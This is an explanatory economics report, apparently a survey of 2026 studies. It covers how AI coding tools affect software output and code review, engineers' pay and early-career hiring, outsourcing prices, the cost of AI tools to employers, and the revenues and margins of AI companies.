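*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Merged pull requests are those that reviewers accept into the main program. Engineers could use as much AI as they liked. By April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2.

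AI may not have caused all of this increase. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and found that starting to use AI, and then using it more, was associated with about 1.5 times as many pull requests. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, and the researchers couldn't tell how much of it came from AI. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while the lightest users gained nothing. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This may help explain why METR's experienced developers, who worked on mature projects, had slowed down.

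The number of pull requests at the company tripled while the number of people reviewing them rose by half. The company kept up by automating reviews. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%. The share that got a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. So people at this company did begin to approve code without checking it closely. In Chen and Stratton's data, by contrast, 79.1% of firms had bought AI review tools, but humans still did most of the reviewing at the typical firm.

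The company's software didn't visibly get worse. The share of changes that engineers later undid stayed flat, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues caution that these measures miss outages and code that becomes hard to maintain, both of which could take longer than ten months to appear.

Evidence from open-source projects is also fairly reassuring. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares five coding agents and reports that their changes to popular projects contained security weaknesses no more often than human changes did. But the odds that a project later undid a change were 2.6 times as high for the worst agent as for the best, so the safety of looser review depends on the tool. People may also have given the agents easier, more clearly specified tasks.

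Another reason to doubt that the limits will last is that the result changed when later data were added. Chen and Stratton's August figures stop in March 2026 and show no detectable gain in finished work. Adding data up to August produced a gain of about 14%. Review was still the bottleneck in the later data, but it did not block all of the gain.

The size of the gain will probably depend on how quickly review improves. Woodruff reports two simulations from the November version. If review continues at its present pace, firms' software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding, output rises by 341.4%, to more than four times its present level. Both model projections assume that customers will want the software.

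Woodruff worries that managers who see the larger number will be tempted to loosen review instead of improving it. Time to approval falls either way, so a manager who watches only that figure can't tell which happened until something breaks, perhaps months later.

Demirer told Eastwood that AI can clear steps that don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. Code review is hard to clear by that test, since most reviewers are people who know the code. But an agent can read all of the code in minutes, so the knowledge it lacks is mostly what nobody wrote down, such as why an odd-looking rule exists and which customer would complain if it were removed.

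## What has AI done to engineers' pay and jobs so far?

By late 2026 AI seemed to have changed who gets hired as an engineer more than what the average engineer earns. American employers have taken on fewer people in their early twenties for work that AI can do or speed up. Danish engineers who use AI chatbots haven't earned detectably more than those who don't. Beyond that the main studies disagree, even about whether pay in occupations exposed to AI has risen or fallen. Most of them cover office work in general, where software development is one of the most exposed occupations.

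### Danish workers who use chatbots

The most direct test compares people who use AI with people in the same occupation who don't. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, and linked their answers to official monthly records of pay and hours.

Chatbot users earned about 9% more than similar non-users where the employer encouraged chatbots, and 4% more where it didn't. But users had earned that much more before ChatGPT existed, so chatbots don't explain the gap. Humlum and Vestergaard compared how pay had changed since November 2022 and found no difference between users and non-users. Their estimates ruled out an average effect above 2%. They found no significant effect on developers' pay either, although the estimate for a single occupation is less precise.

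The average user reported saving only 2.8% of working time. If employers had passed on 70% of that in pay, the raise would have been just under the 2% limit, and the study could have missed it. People who said they saved more than an hour a day provide a better test, because an hour is an eighth of a working day and a raise of that size would be hard to miss. Their pay hadn't grown detectably faster either.

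Humlum and Vestergaard's estimate that only 3–7% of the gain reaches workers comes from the 2025 version of their paper. It compares how much people said AI had changed their earnings with how much time they said it had saved them, and doesn't use pay records. They advise caution about the exact figures. The 7% share applies where employers encouraged the use of AI. Developers in those workplaces reported saving about 7% of their time, which for a developer on $200,000 is worth $14,000 a year and would bring a raise of about $1,000. The paper also cites a Swedish study in which workers received 26% of productivity gains specific to them and 10% of gains specific to their firm. At those rates, the same developer's raise would be about $3,600 or $1,400.

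In a competitive labour market, an engineer who learned to use AI without help should receive the whole gain, because a rival employer would pay for the skill. An employer that invested in AI should keep the return on its investment. The Danish answers show the opposite, with workers whose employers didn't encourage AI receiving the smallest share. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that these workers are in a weak position to ask for more money for using a tool their employer hasn't endorsed. Workers may also accept easier or more pleasant work instead of a raise. But 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks. These answers are hard to reconcile with the Korean survey in the first section, which suggested that workers took most of the gain as leisure.

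Denmark's pay-setting could also hide an effect on pay, since collective agreements cover about 82% of workers in Denmark and about 12% in the United States. But most Danes in the survey negotiate their own pay every year within those agreements, and developers, whose pay is flexible, did no better than teachers, whose pay follows a central agreement.

Chatbot users who changed occupation saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster between November 2022 and December 2024 than those of other employed Danes. That comparison group includes everyone who stayed in their occupation, and people often switch for higher pay, so the 12 points don't measure the effect of AI. Users were also more likely than non-users to switch, which on average added work in a new occupation equal to about 4% of a full-time job. If that extra work paid 12% more, the average user's earnings would rise by about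 0.5%, too little for the study to detect. Chatbot use was most strongly linked to switching among people moving into IT support and office work, which need no formal qualification. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots supply some of the knowledge newcomers lack.

### Exposed occupations in the United States

Researchers compare occupations to detect AI's effect on an occupation as a whole, which comparing users with non-users can't show. If employers need fewer developers, pay may stagnate for all of them, whether or not they use AI.

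In *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) compared an occupation at the 90th percentile of AI exposure with one at the 10th, before and after ChatGPT, in American industries that rely on knowledge work, such as information, finance and professional services. By 2025, the median hourly wage in the more exposed occupation had fallen 4.9% relative to the less exposed one, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics data. Employment hadn't changed detectably.

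The fall is relative to pay in jobs less exposed to AI. Suppose two jobs each pay $100,000, and pay rises to $110,000 in the one with little exposure to AI and to $104,600 in the exposed one. Pay in the exposed job has fallen 4.9% relative to the other, even though both rose.

By the Bureau's figures, the median developer earned $127,260 in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, and $135,980 in May 2025. Pay rose 7%, but consumer prices rose about 10%, so the median developer could buy roughly 3% less. AI may not be the reason, because technology companies had raised pay and hired heavily during the pandemic, then cut back as interest rates rose. The Bureau's figures leave out pay in shares, so they are a poor guide to engineers' pay at the largest companies.

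Relative pay fell more for new hires than for existing staff. Azar and colleagues also used data from Revelio, a company that compiles online career profiles and job advertisements, to compare occupations within the same firm. Between the period before ChatGPT and the first half of 2026, starting pay in the more exposed occupations fell 10.8% relative to the less exposed ones, and advertised pay fell 8.7%. Starting pay is the less reliable measure, because Revelio estimates it from job titles, employers, visa filings and pay that people report online, while the advertised figures come directly from job posts.

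The loss depended on a job's level more than on the worker's age:

- in junior posts, starting pay fell by about 7.5%;
- in mid-level posts, it fell by 3.2%;
- in senior posts, it fell by 1.8%, which is not statistically significant.

Junior workers over 40 lost at least as much as those in their twenties, so inexperience with office life can't be the whole explanation.

Workers in exposed jobs also became less likely to change employer. Moves from one job straight to another fell by 2.8 percentage points a year, or 29% of their earlier rate, while moves out of work didn't rise. People's decisions to leave came to depend less on how much their employer paid. Putting Azar and colleagues' estimates into the markdown formula suggests that, in the most exposed fifth of jobs, employers went from paying about 91% of marginal product to about 85%. With marginal product unchanged, that alone would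 cut pay by 6%. The formula makes strong assumptions, and the researchers call their own version of this calculation an illustration. They also point out that employers may not have gained lasting power, because people stay in poorly paid jobs when there are fewer good ones to move to.

The size of the fall is uncertain. Azar and colleagues weighted their comparisons to make exposed and less exposed occupations more alike. Without that weighting, the estimated fall in the Bureau's data is only about a quarter as large. They found a fall in every version they tried, including one that compared people in the same occupation, firm and city whose detailed job types differed in exposure.

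Another study, *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025), found that pay had risen in the American occupations more exposed to AI. It used the Current Population Survey, a monthly household survey, up to August 2025. It compared each occupation of above-median exposure with a blend of less exposed occupations whose pay had followed the same path before ChatGPT. After ChatGPT's release, weekly earnings grew by $89 more in the exposed occupations, in 2010 prices, while unemployment hardly changed. At 2025 prices the gain is about $130 a week, or almost $7,000 a year, which is about as much as a developer on the median wage would lose from a 4.9% pay cut.

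A change in how the survey records high pay may explain part of the gain. Until April 2024 it recorded anyone who earned more than $2,884 a week, about $150,000 a year, as earning that amount. Since then it has recorded high earners as earning the average pay of the top 3%. Suppose 10% of people in an exposed occupation are above the limit, against 2% elsewhere, and the recorded pay of everyone above it jumps by $1,500 a week. Average recorded pay then rises by $150 in the exposed occupation and by $30 elsewhere, although nobody got a raise. Chen and colleagues mention the change but describe no correction for it, and they found that earnings in exposed occupations rose most sharply in 2024 and 2025. Their result is therefore weak evidence that engineers' pay has gone up.

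### Fewer jobs for people in their early twenties

The largest effect in any of the studies is on the number of young people in jobs exposed to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs the payroll for many American employers. From January 2021 to June 2026, it follows a fixed set of firms that together have 3.5 to 5 million employees, and it sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure.

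Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of employees aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left the number of young workers in the exposed jobs about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs. Only about half of that gap is an actual fall in employment, and the rest is missed growth. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the exposed jobs grew by about 10%.

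Firms did this by hiring fewer young people, not by pushing more of them out. Young workers in exposed jobs became less likely to leave. The shortfall was still growing, up from 15% in July 2025. Leaving out computer occupations or technology firms made little difference to it, which suggests that cutbacks in the technology industry are not the main cause.

Three of the researchers' own checks weaken the case that AI caused all of the shortfall:

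- **Education.** The most exposed occupations employ many graduates. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed group halved, from 18 percentage points to 9. Graduates may have had a bad few years for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. But AI may also be best at what people learn at college, and then the comparison removes part of its effect.
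- **Earlier trends.** Exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic and then fell back. By late 2022, though, the boom had unwound, and the gap has kept widening since.
- **Other data.** In the Census Bureau's national survey, the gap that opened between 2022 and 2024 was 2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero, against 13 points in the ADP data. In professional, information and financial services, where many engineers work, the two sources agreed closely, at 21 and 23 points.

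Early-career jobs also declined in Denmark, including in software development. Humlum and Vestergaard know which Danish employers encouraged AI, so they could compare workplaces, and they found that the decline was no faster at those that encouraged chatbots. They calculate that those workplaces can account for at most 0.14 points of a 0.6-point fall in young workers' share of jobs. The rest could be due to macroeconomic conditions, or to employers who stopped hiring graduates because they expected AI to do the work, even if their own staff hardly used it yet.

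Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little sign that pay had adjusted. Salaries moved similarly in jobs more and less exposed to AI, and young recruits' starting pay was not clearly related to exposure. People of all ages who stayed with the same employer got somewhat smaller raises in exposed jobs. The records cover only base salary, not bonuses or shares. This matters less for young engineers, because shares make up a larger part of senior engineers' pay.

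For a while after ChatGPT's release, pay grew somewhat faster for software developers aged 22 to 25 than for older developers, though the difference had shrunk by 2026. Researchers suggest that firms may have cut back mainly on lower-paid recruits, which would raise the average pay of the young developers who remained.

### Twenty-nine cents of each extra dollar

The studies described so far measure pay or jobs. To find how the gains are split, a researcher also has to measure output. Johnston and Makridis (2026), in *AI, Output, and Employment*, did this with administrative data on nearly all American employers. They used the fact that an industry's mix of occupations varies by state, so AI could help the same industry more in one state than in another. The oil industry, for example, employs a different mix of programmers and bid writers in Texas than in Oklahoma. The researchers followed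 output and employment in each state's industries from 2017 to 2024.

Makridis and Johnston report in ProMarket, a University of Chicago website, that where exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher, output was about 10% higher by 2024, employment 3.9% higher and the wage bill (the total employers paid their staff) 4.8% higher. They conclude that workers received about 29 cents of every extra dollar of output.

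The sum is easy to repeat. Suppose an industry's output is $100, of which workers get $60, the labour share that Makridis and Johnston assume. Output rises by 10% to $110. The wage bill rises by 4.8% to $62.88. Workers therefore get $2.88 of the extra $10, which is 29%. In general:

workers' share of the gain = labour share × growth in wage bill ÷ growth in output

Makridis and Johnston add that the labour share falls by five percentage points. By their own numbers, it falls from 60% to 57.2% ($62.88 ÷ $110), a little under three points. They seem to have given a percentage as percentage points, since the labour share falls by about 5% of its former level, which is close to the difference between the two growth rates (10% and 4.8%).

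The abstract of their working paper gives output growth as 7%, not 10%. The table shows the difference this makes if the wage bill still grew by 4.8%.

| | Before | Output up 10% | Output up 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $100 | $110 | $107 |
| Wage bill | $60 | $62.88 | $62.88 |
| Left for owners and equipment | $40 | $47.12 | $44.12 |
| Labour share | 60% | 57.2% | 58.8% |
| Workers' share of the extra output | | 29% | 41% |

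So the workers' share could be anywhere from about 30% to 40%, before allowing for statistical error. Part of the remainder pays for computers, software and the return that investors could earn elsewhere, so it is not all profit, although the article implies that it is.

The 29 cents are also much more than existing employees gained. The wage bill grew by 4.8%, but the number of employees grew by 3.9%, so pay per person rose by less than 1%. Of the 29 cents, about 23 went to the additional workers and between 5 and 6 to raises. Some of the additional workers presumably came from other jobs, so they gained only the difference between their new pay and their old pay. Output per worker rose by 5.9%. At that rate, 10% more output per worker brings about 1.5% more pay, which is at the top of the range that Card and colleagues found for firms in general.

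AI may not have caused any of this. The effects begin in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Makridis and Johnston credit earlier tools such as GitHub Copilot, but in 2021 Copilot was only available as a limited preview, and few firms can have got much extra output from it. Their method does remove the effects of anything that affected a whole industry nationwide or a whole state, so any other cause would have to have favoured office work in particular industries and states. Remote work could have done this by letting companies move jobs to new places.

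The average may also overstate how well engineers have done. Employment grew by about 4% where AI needs a person to work with it, but did not change significantly where AI can do tasks alone, and total wages there fell slightly. Makridis and Johnston put software development in the second category.

The national labour share is even less informative. It reached a record low in early 2026, but most of its fall since 2000 came before 2015, before engineers were writing software with AI. Johnston and Makridis compare industries more exposed to AI with less exposed ones, so their three points can't simply be subtracted from the national figure.

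### Why the studies disagree

The table sets the five studies side by side.

| Study | Groups compared | Data to | Pay | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | chatbot users and non-users in the same Danish occupations | December 2024 | no effect above 2% | no change where employers encourage AI |
| Azar and colleagues | more and less exposed US occupations | 2025; June 2026 for new hires | down 4.9%; starting pay down 10.8% | no detectable change |
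| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | young US workers in more and less exposed occupations | June 2026 | little difference in base salary | 19% below less exposed peers |
| Chen and colleagues | US occupations above and below median exposure | August 2025 | up $89 a week in 2010 prices | unemployment almost unchanged |
| Makridis and Johnston | US industries in states with more and less exposed workforces | 2024 | wage bill up 4.8%, pay per person about 1% | up 3.9% |

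Much of the disagreement comes from which groups are compared. Suppose Ann and Ben are developers who earn $150,000 each, and only Ann uses AI. Their employer expects to need fewer developers, so it gives them each a 1% raise, while its electricians get 6%. Comparing AI users with non-users shows no effect, because Ann and Ben got the same raise. Comparing occupations shows that developers' pay fell by almost 5% relative to electricians' pay. Both results are correct, because developers' pay rose but electricians' pay rose more.

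Humlum and Vestergaard think that AI has had little effect on Danish workers who don't use it. After ChatGPT appeared, the 11 exposed occupations kept a stable share of all Danish hours and earnings, about 20%. Non-users also did equally well whether or not their employer encouraged chatbot use. In Humlum and Vestergaard's model of the labour market, AI can hardly have affected non-users if it changed so little for users and for the workplaces that encouraged it. In their survey, 99.5% of non-users said that AI hadn't changed their earnings, but this is weaker evidence because non-users can't know what raises they would have received without AI. Comparisons of occupations also have a weakness, because anything else that hurt exposed occupations after 2022 gets counted as an effect of AI.

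The employment figures conflict less than they seem to. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the people in the ADP data, so their employment can fall sharply while an occupation's total employment hardly changes, which is what Azar and colleagues observed.

Azar and colleagues found a large relative fall in starting pay for new hires, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found none for young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use ADP's records of what employers pay, while Azar and colleagues use starting salaries from Revelio that are partly estimated, so ADP is the better source for salaries. But advertised pay also fell in Revelio's data, and Azar and colleagues compare occupations within the same firm, which removes the effect of some firms paying better than others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare average starting pay across all the firms in their data. That average can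 hold steady while each firm offers less if well-paying firms make up a growing share of hiring in jobs exposed to AI.

Average pay in an industry can also rise because workers move into better-paid occupations, even if pay within each occupation stays the same. Johnston and Makridis's wage estimates are much larger when they include these moves. The people who move do gain, but the larger estimates don't show what a developer who stays in the same job can expect.

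Finally, the studies cover different periods. The Danish study and the study of industries both end in 2024, when most people used AI as a chatbot or for suggestions. Azar and colleagues' estimate for starting pay grew steadily and was largest in 2026. Agents became widely used only in 2025 and 2026, and even Chen and Stratton's data on finished software didn't show a gain from them until the summer of 2026. No pay study yet covers a period in which firms were clearly getting more software from agents.

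### Junior and senior engineers

The newest figures suggest a widening gap between beginners and experienced engineers in the software job market. *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports research by the Burning Glass Institute and Girls Who Code, which found that job ads for beginner developers fell by 27% in four years while pay for senior developers jumped. More recently, total demand has been recovering. *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that American software listings rose by 15%, led by senior and AI-related jobs, while employment of young developers fell by 20%.

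Tech Times UK's *AI Is Cutting Jobs While AI-Exposed Pay Rises* (2026), an article on figures from the job site Indeed, reports that advertised pay in AI-exposed roles has risen 46% since 2021 before inflation, with experienced workers gaining most. Consumer prices rose by more than a fifth in that time, so inflation may account for less than half of the increase.

Some of the rest may come from a change in which jobs firms advertise. For example, if firms advertise 100 junior posts at $90,000 and 100 senior posts at $180,000, the average is $135,000. Cutting the junior posts by 27% raises the average by 5%, to $142,000, even though neither junior nor senior pay has changed. This effect is too small to explain a 46% rise, but it shows how average advertised pay can rise while there are fewer jobs for beginners.

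Azar and colleagues' figures avoid this problem because they cover each level separately. A junior who earned $100,000 and a senior who earned $200,000 would now earn $92,500 and $196,400, if each would otherwise have kept pace with people in less exposed jobs. The senior's pay would have risen from 2 to 2.12 times the junior's. This fits Autor and Thompson's prediction that coding assistants would lower juniors' starting pay, but not their prediction that seniors' pay would rise. So far, seniors in exposed jobs have only roughly kept pace with seniors elsewhere.

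The effect on jobs also seems to depend on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of what people ask Claude to do to separate occupations in which AI mostly does the task itself from those in which it mostly helps a person. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 10% for each additional standard deviation of use that automates tasks. Use that assists people with tasks made no clear difference to young workers but went with slightly more jobs for workers over 40. They suggest that AI replaces book knowledge more easily than knowledge gained from experience, and that new graduates have mostly book knowledge.

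Other causes could produce the same pattern. Some economists blame remote work, arguing that juniors who never sit near seniors are harder to train. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained after they accounted for how easily people could do each job from home. Other researchers, using online profiles and job advertisements instead of payroll records, found that most of the gap disappeared after the same adjustment.

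Learning to use AI may raise an engineer's pay, but probably by less than headline salaries suggest. In China, software and algorithm jobs in newer technologies pay an average of 456,000 yuan a year, 1.6 times as much as traditional programming jobs (Caixin's *稳就业｜AI时代，程序员转型进行时* (2026)), but employers are probably hiring different people for different work. When Azar and colleagues compared American workers starting in the same occupation, firm and city, those who listed AI skills on their profiles earned only 8–9% more. Starting pay fell in places where more workers listed such skills. An engineer can therefore gain by learning AI before colleagues do, but the advantage may shrink once they learn it too.

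## How much of the gain goes to customers and to the makers of AI tools?

Where software has a visible price, customers are getting much of the gain from AI. In 2026 some clients of outsourcing companies asked to pay 25% to 30% less for the same work. AI companies collect large and fast-growing fees for their tools, but they spend most of that money on computing, and rivals soon offer the same performance for far less.

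### Outsourced software

A company that hires an outside firm to write and maintain its programs agrees the price in a contract, so a productivity gain can quickly lower that price. India's IT services industry earns $315 billion a year, much of it from such contracts. *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts* (Ishwarbharath, Abhirami and Suresh, 2026) reports that clients of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys, Wipro, HCLTech and Cognizant are demanding steep price cuts. The chief executive of Persistent Systems, a smaller competitor, said clients wanted the same work done faster and for 25% to 30% less.

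Some clients ask for better terms before their contracts expire. Dhruvaraj (2026) reports in *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle* that some ask for cuts of 25% to 30% halfway through, while others want more work for the same money or a share of the savings. An analyst at the research firm Gartner told Dhruvaraj that such renegotiations are becoming more common but not yet widespread, and that most involve large clients that can measure what AI has saved.

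Who gets the gain first depends on the type of contract. Suppose a client pays an outsourcer $100,000 a year for each of five engineers, who cost the outsourcer $80,000 each, and AI then lets three of them do all the work. The table shows thousands of dollars a year and leaves out the cost of the AI tool.

| Contract | Client pays | Outsourcer's costs | Outsourcer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 500 | 400 | 100 |
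| Fee per engineer | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| Fixed fee until renewal | 500 | 240 | 260 |
| Fixed fee, savings split equally | 420 | 240 | 180 |
| Fixed fee, reopened and cut by 25% to 30% | 350 to 375 | 240 | 110 to 135 |

An outsourcer that charges per engineer or per hour earns less if it uses AI well, which discourages it from doing so. A fixed fee removes that problem, but the client then gets none of the savings until the contract is renewed. Fees tied to results are a compromise. In February 2026 Cognizant agreed to split AI-related savings with the truck maker Daimler Truck. Under a 2025 contract to manage cloud computing for the German utility E.ON, HCLTech gets nothing in the first year, and its later fees depend on efficiency gains and other results. At TCS, results now determine the fees in about 80% of contracts for finance, human resources and other business services, roughly double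 the share in late 2023. That figure may not apply to software development.

In the table, AI saves the outsourcer enough to cover the client's price cut. If AI saves less than the price cut, the difference comes out of the outsourcer's profit. Chen and Stratton's latest estimate is that firms with AI agents finish 13.7% more work. At that rate, the five engineers' work would cost the outsourcer $352,000, a saving of $48,000, and a 25% price cut would reduce its profit from $100,000 to $23,000.

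Only part of that 25% is due to AI. Before AI, clients typically got discounts of 15% to 25% when they renewed a contract, and the bank Nomura estimates that they now save 25% to 40% (Webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026)). AI seems to have added 10 to 15 percentage points. Finishing 13.7% more work with the same staff lowers the cost of each task by 12%, so clients may be getting roughly the whole saving. The match could be a coincidence, because Chen and Stratton studied different firms, and outsourcers do a lot of testing and routine maintenance, where AI may save more.

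Some outsourcers have promised far more than 12%. Tech Mahindra's chief executive, Mohit Joshi, said rivals were guaranteeing prices based on productivity gains of 70% to 80% over five to seven years. Suppose a contract costs $10 million a year to deliver, and the outsourcer offers to do it for $5.9 million because it expects a 70% gain. If the gain is only 30%, the work costs $7.7 million, so the outsourcer loses $1.8 million a year and the client gets more than the whole gain. Infosys says it has walked away from contracts that no longer made economic sense.

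Nomura expects AI-led price cuts to lower the Indian industry's revenue by 3% to 4% in the year to March 2027. Only some contracts come up for renewal each year, so total revenue falls by much less than the price cuts of 25% or more. If contracts last four years on average, about a quarter are renewed each year, and an extra discount of 10 to 15 percentage points on those would lower total revenue by 2.5% to 3.8%.

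Nomura thinks the drag could start to ease within two to three quarters, because a large part of the business has already been through one round of cuts. That would help outsourcers, and their clients would keep the lower prices.

Engineers' pay depends on whether clients spend the savings on more software. TCS says that new work has so far made up for the lost revenue. In April to June 2026, revenue grew by 1% to 3% at TCS, Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech, and by 16% and a third at the mid-sized firms Persistent and Coforge. Clients are therefore spending at least as much as before, although prices have fallen. This would fit a price elasticity of about 1 in the pay formula, at which engineers' pay stays the same. But the growth may have other causes, and the mid-sized firms won some of their work from the larger ones.

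The youngest engineers have less reason for optimism. TCS cut more than 12,000 jobs in 2025. V. Balakrishnan, a former chief financial officer of Infosys, says the big firms no longer need large numbers of beginners to write basic code.

The clients are themselves businesses. If Daimler Truck saves money on software, truck buyers benefit only if competition forces it to charge less for trucks.

### Software without a price

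Much software never has a price, because a company's engineers write it for the company's own use. Outsourced work can also stop having a price when a client starts doing it in-house with AI, as some clients have.

Suppose a bank has a million customers and ten engineers who cost it $2 million a year. If AI saves 12% of that, the bank gains $240,000 a year before paying for the tool. It could keep the money, build more features, or cut its charges by 24 cents a year per customer, too little for most customers to notice. Even if competition forces the bank to pass on the whole gain, customers get it through lower bank charges rather than lower software prices.

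National statisticians generally value software that a firm makes for itself by what it cost to make, which is mostly engineers' pay. If the engineers produce more for the same pay, the recorded value of their work hardly changes.

### Packaged and subscription software

There is little evidence on how AI has changed the price of packaged and subscription software. Analysts warned in July 2026 that companies' software budgets could soar as AI bills rise (Hale 2026, *Experts warn software budgets could be set to soar*). Larger budgets could result from higher prices or from companies buying more.

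Prices are likely to fall less for subscription software than for outsourcing, because an outsourcer has to pay engineers for each project, while a subscription company can sell the same program many times. Suppose an accounting program has 10,000 customers who each pay $1,000 a year, and the company spends $2 million of that $10 million on the engineers who maintain it. If AI cuts the cost of those engineers by 12%, passing on the entire saving would lower the price by only 2.4%, to $976.

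Customers also find it hard to leave a program that holds years of their records, so the company may not have to lower its price. They could still gain if the company uses the engineers' extra time to improve the program without charging more.

Prices would fall further if AI made it cheap to build a rival program. Investors have worried about this since AI coding tools improved, and shares in software companies around the world have fallen. So far, there is more evidence of this worry in share prices than in what customers pay. The new programs that Demirer and colleagues counted in the app stores have mostly not attracted users away from older ones, and changing accounting programs is riskier for a business than trying a new app.

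### What firms pay for AI tools

Employers' spending on AI varies widely. Claude Code cost large companies an average of $13 a day per developer in 2026, up from $6 some months earlier (Rojas 2026, *A coding assistant now bills $13 a day per programmer*). That comes to about $3,000 per developer over a year of 230 working days.

In October 2026 Apple cut the daily AI allowance of some engineers from $300 to $200, according to *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* (Blake, 2026). An engineer who used the whole allowance every working day would now cost Apple $46,000 a year in AI, down from $69,000.

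Figures from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, show an even wider range. In June 2026 the top 1% of firms spent $7,500 a month per employee on AI, while the median firm spent $11.38 (Dina (2026), in *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month*). The investor Tomasz Tunguz gives $89,000 and $137 a year per engineer (Tunguz (2026), in *When AI Costs More Than the Engineer*). These are almost exactly Ramp's monthly figures multiplied by 12, so he seems to have treated spending per employee as spending per engineer. If engineers make up a tenth of the median firm's staff and account for all its AI spending, the firm spends about $1,370 a year on each engineer rather than $137.

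The engineer in the first section produced software that sold for $300,000 a year. The last column below shows how much more software this engineer must produce, sold at the old price, to pay for the AI.

| | AI spending per year | Extra output needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Median firm, per employee (Ramp) | $137 | 0.05% |
| Average Claude Code user at a large company | $3,000 | 1% |
| Heavy use of agents, upper estimate from *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* | $24,000 | 8% |
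| Full use of Apple's lower allowance | $46,000 | 15% |
| Top 1% of firms, per employee (Ramp) | $90,000 | 30% |

The average gain is 13.7%, or $41,100. A $3,000 tool costs 7% of that, and $46,000 of AI costs more than all of it. Heavy users presumably gain more than average, or expect to, but an employer can't tell from the AI bill whether they do.

This helps explain why firms complain about cost. Axios's *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites an AI consultant who said that one client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. The consultant's account is secondhand, but companies are clearly trying to spend less. AT&T, for example, sends simpler questions to cheaper models, which has cut the cost of some advanced tasks by up to 56%.

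In June 2026, forecasters predicted that AI coding would cost more than developers' salaries by 2028 (Hale, 2026, *'Token discipline will not emerge through developer choice alone'*). At the top 1% of firms, AI spending per employee is already about two thirds of the median American developer's wage. But the average Claude Code bill would have to grow about 45-fold to reach that wage, and employers would have to see much larger gains than they do now before agreeing to pay that much.

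### How much the AI companies keep

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier (Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic counts all sales made through cloud companies while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. Coding accounts for only part of each company's revenue.

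Despite this revenue, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter. It reports an adjusted profit of 15% of revenue, but that leaves out pay in shares and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. OpenAI's adjusted loss was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue.

Much of the money goes to the companies that supply computing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the quarter, almost 60% of its revenue. The companies that design chips and run data centres may therefore capture more of the gain from AI coding than the companies that sell the tools.

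If Anthropic keeps 15% of a $3,000 fee, it makes $450 a year from the average engineer who uses Claude Code, about 1% of the $41,100 gain. Nordhaus estimated that innovators in general keep 2.2% of the gain from their innovations. The estimate for Anthropic is rough because 15% is an average over everything it sells. It also leaves out the part of AI companies' earnings that goes to their own researchers, whose pay counts as a cost.

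### Why prices fall while bills rise

The cost of AI of a given quality is falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, which compounds to about a 13-fold fall in a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model cost 30 cents a question to score 75% on a difficult science test. Less than 18 months later, another model reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

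None of the five tests measures programming, and other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the price of a given level of performance fell 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, and another in which it fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on a second. A reader of Roodman and Bye's post pointed out that a finished piece of work also needs retries, checks and a person to approve it. Their cost probably falls much more slowly, for the same reason that code review slows down software teams.

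AI companies' losses may explain some of the fall in prices, but OpenAI's figures suggest they can't explain most of it. OpenAI's adjusted costs were about $20.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, so it would have had to charge roughly twice as much to cover them, assuming customers bought the same amount. Prices fell 13-fold a year, so doubling them would undo less than four months of the fall.

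Competition also limits what AI companies can charge. A customer who can choose between two models will pay extra for the better one only up to the value of the difference:

highest price for the newest model = price of the next best model + extra value of the newest

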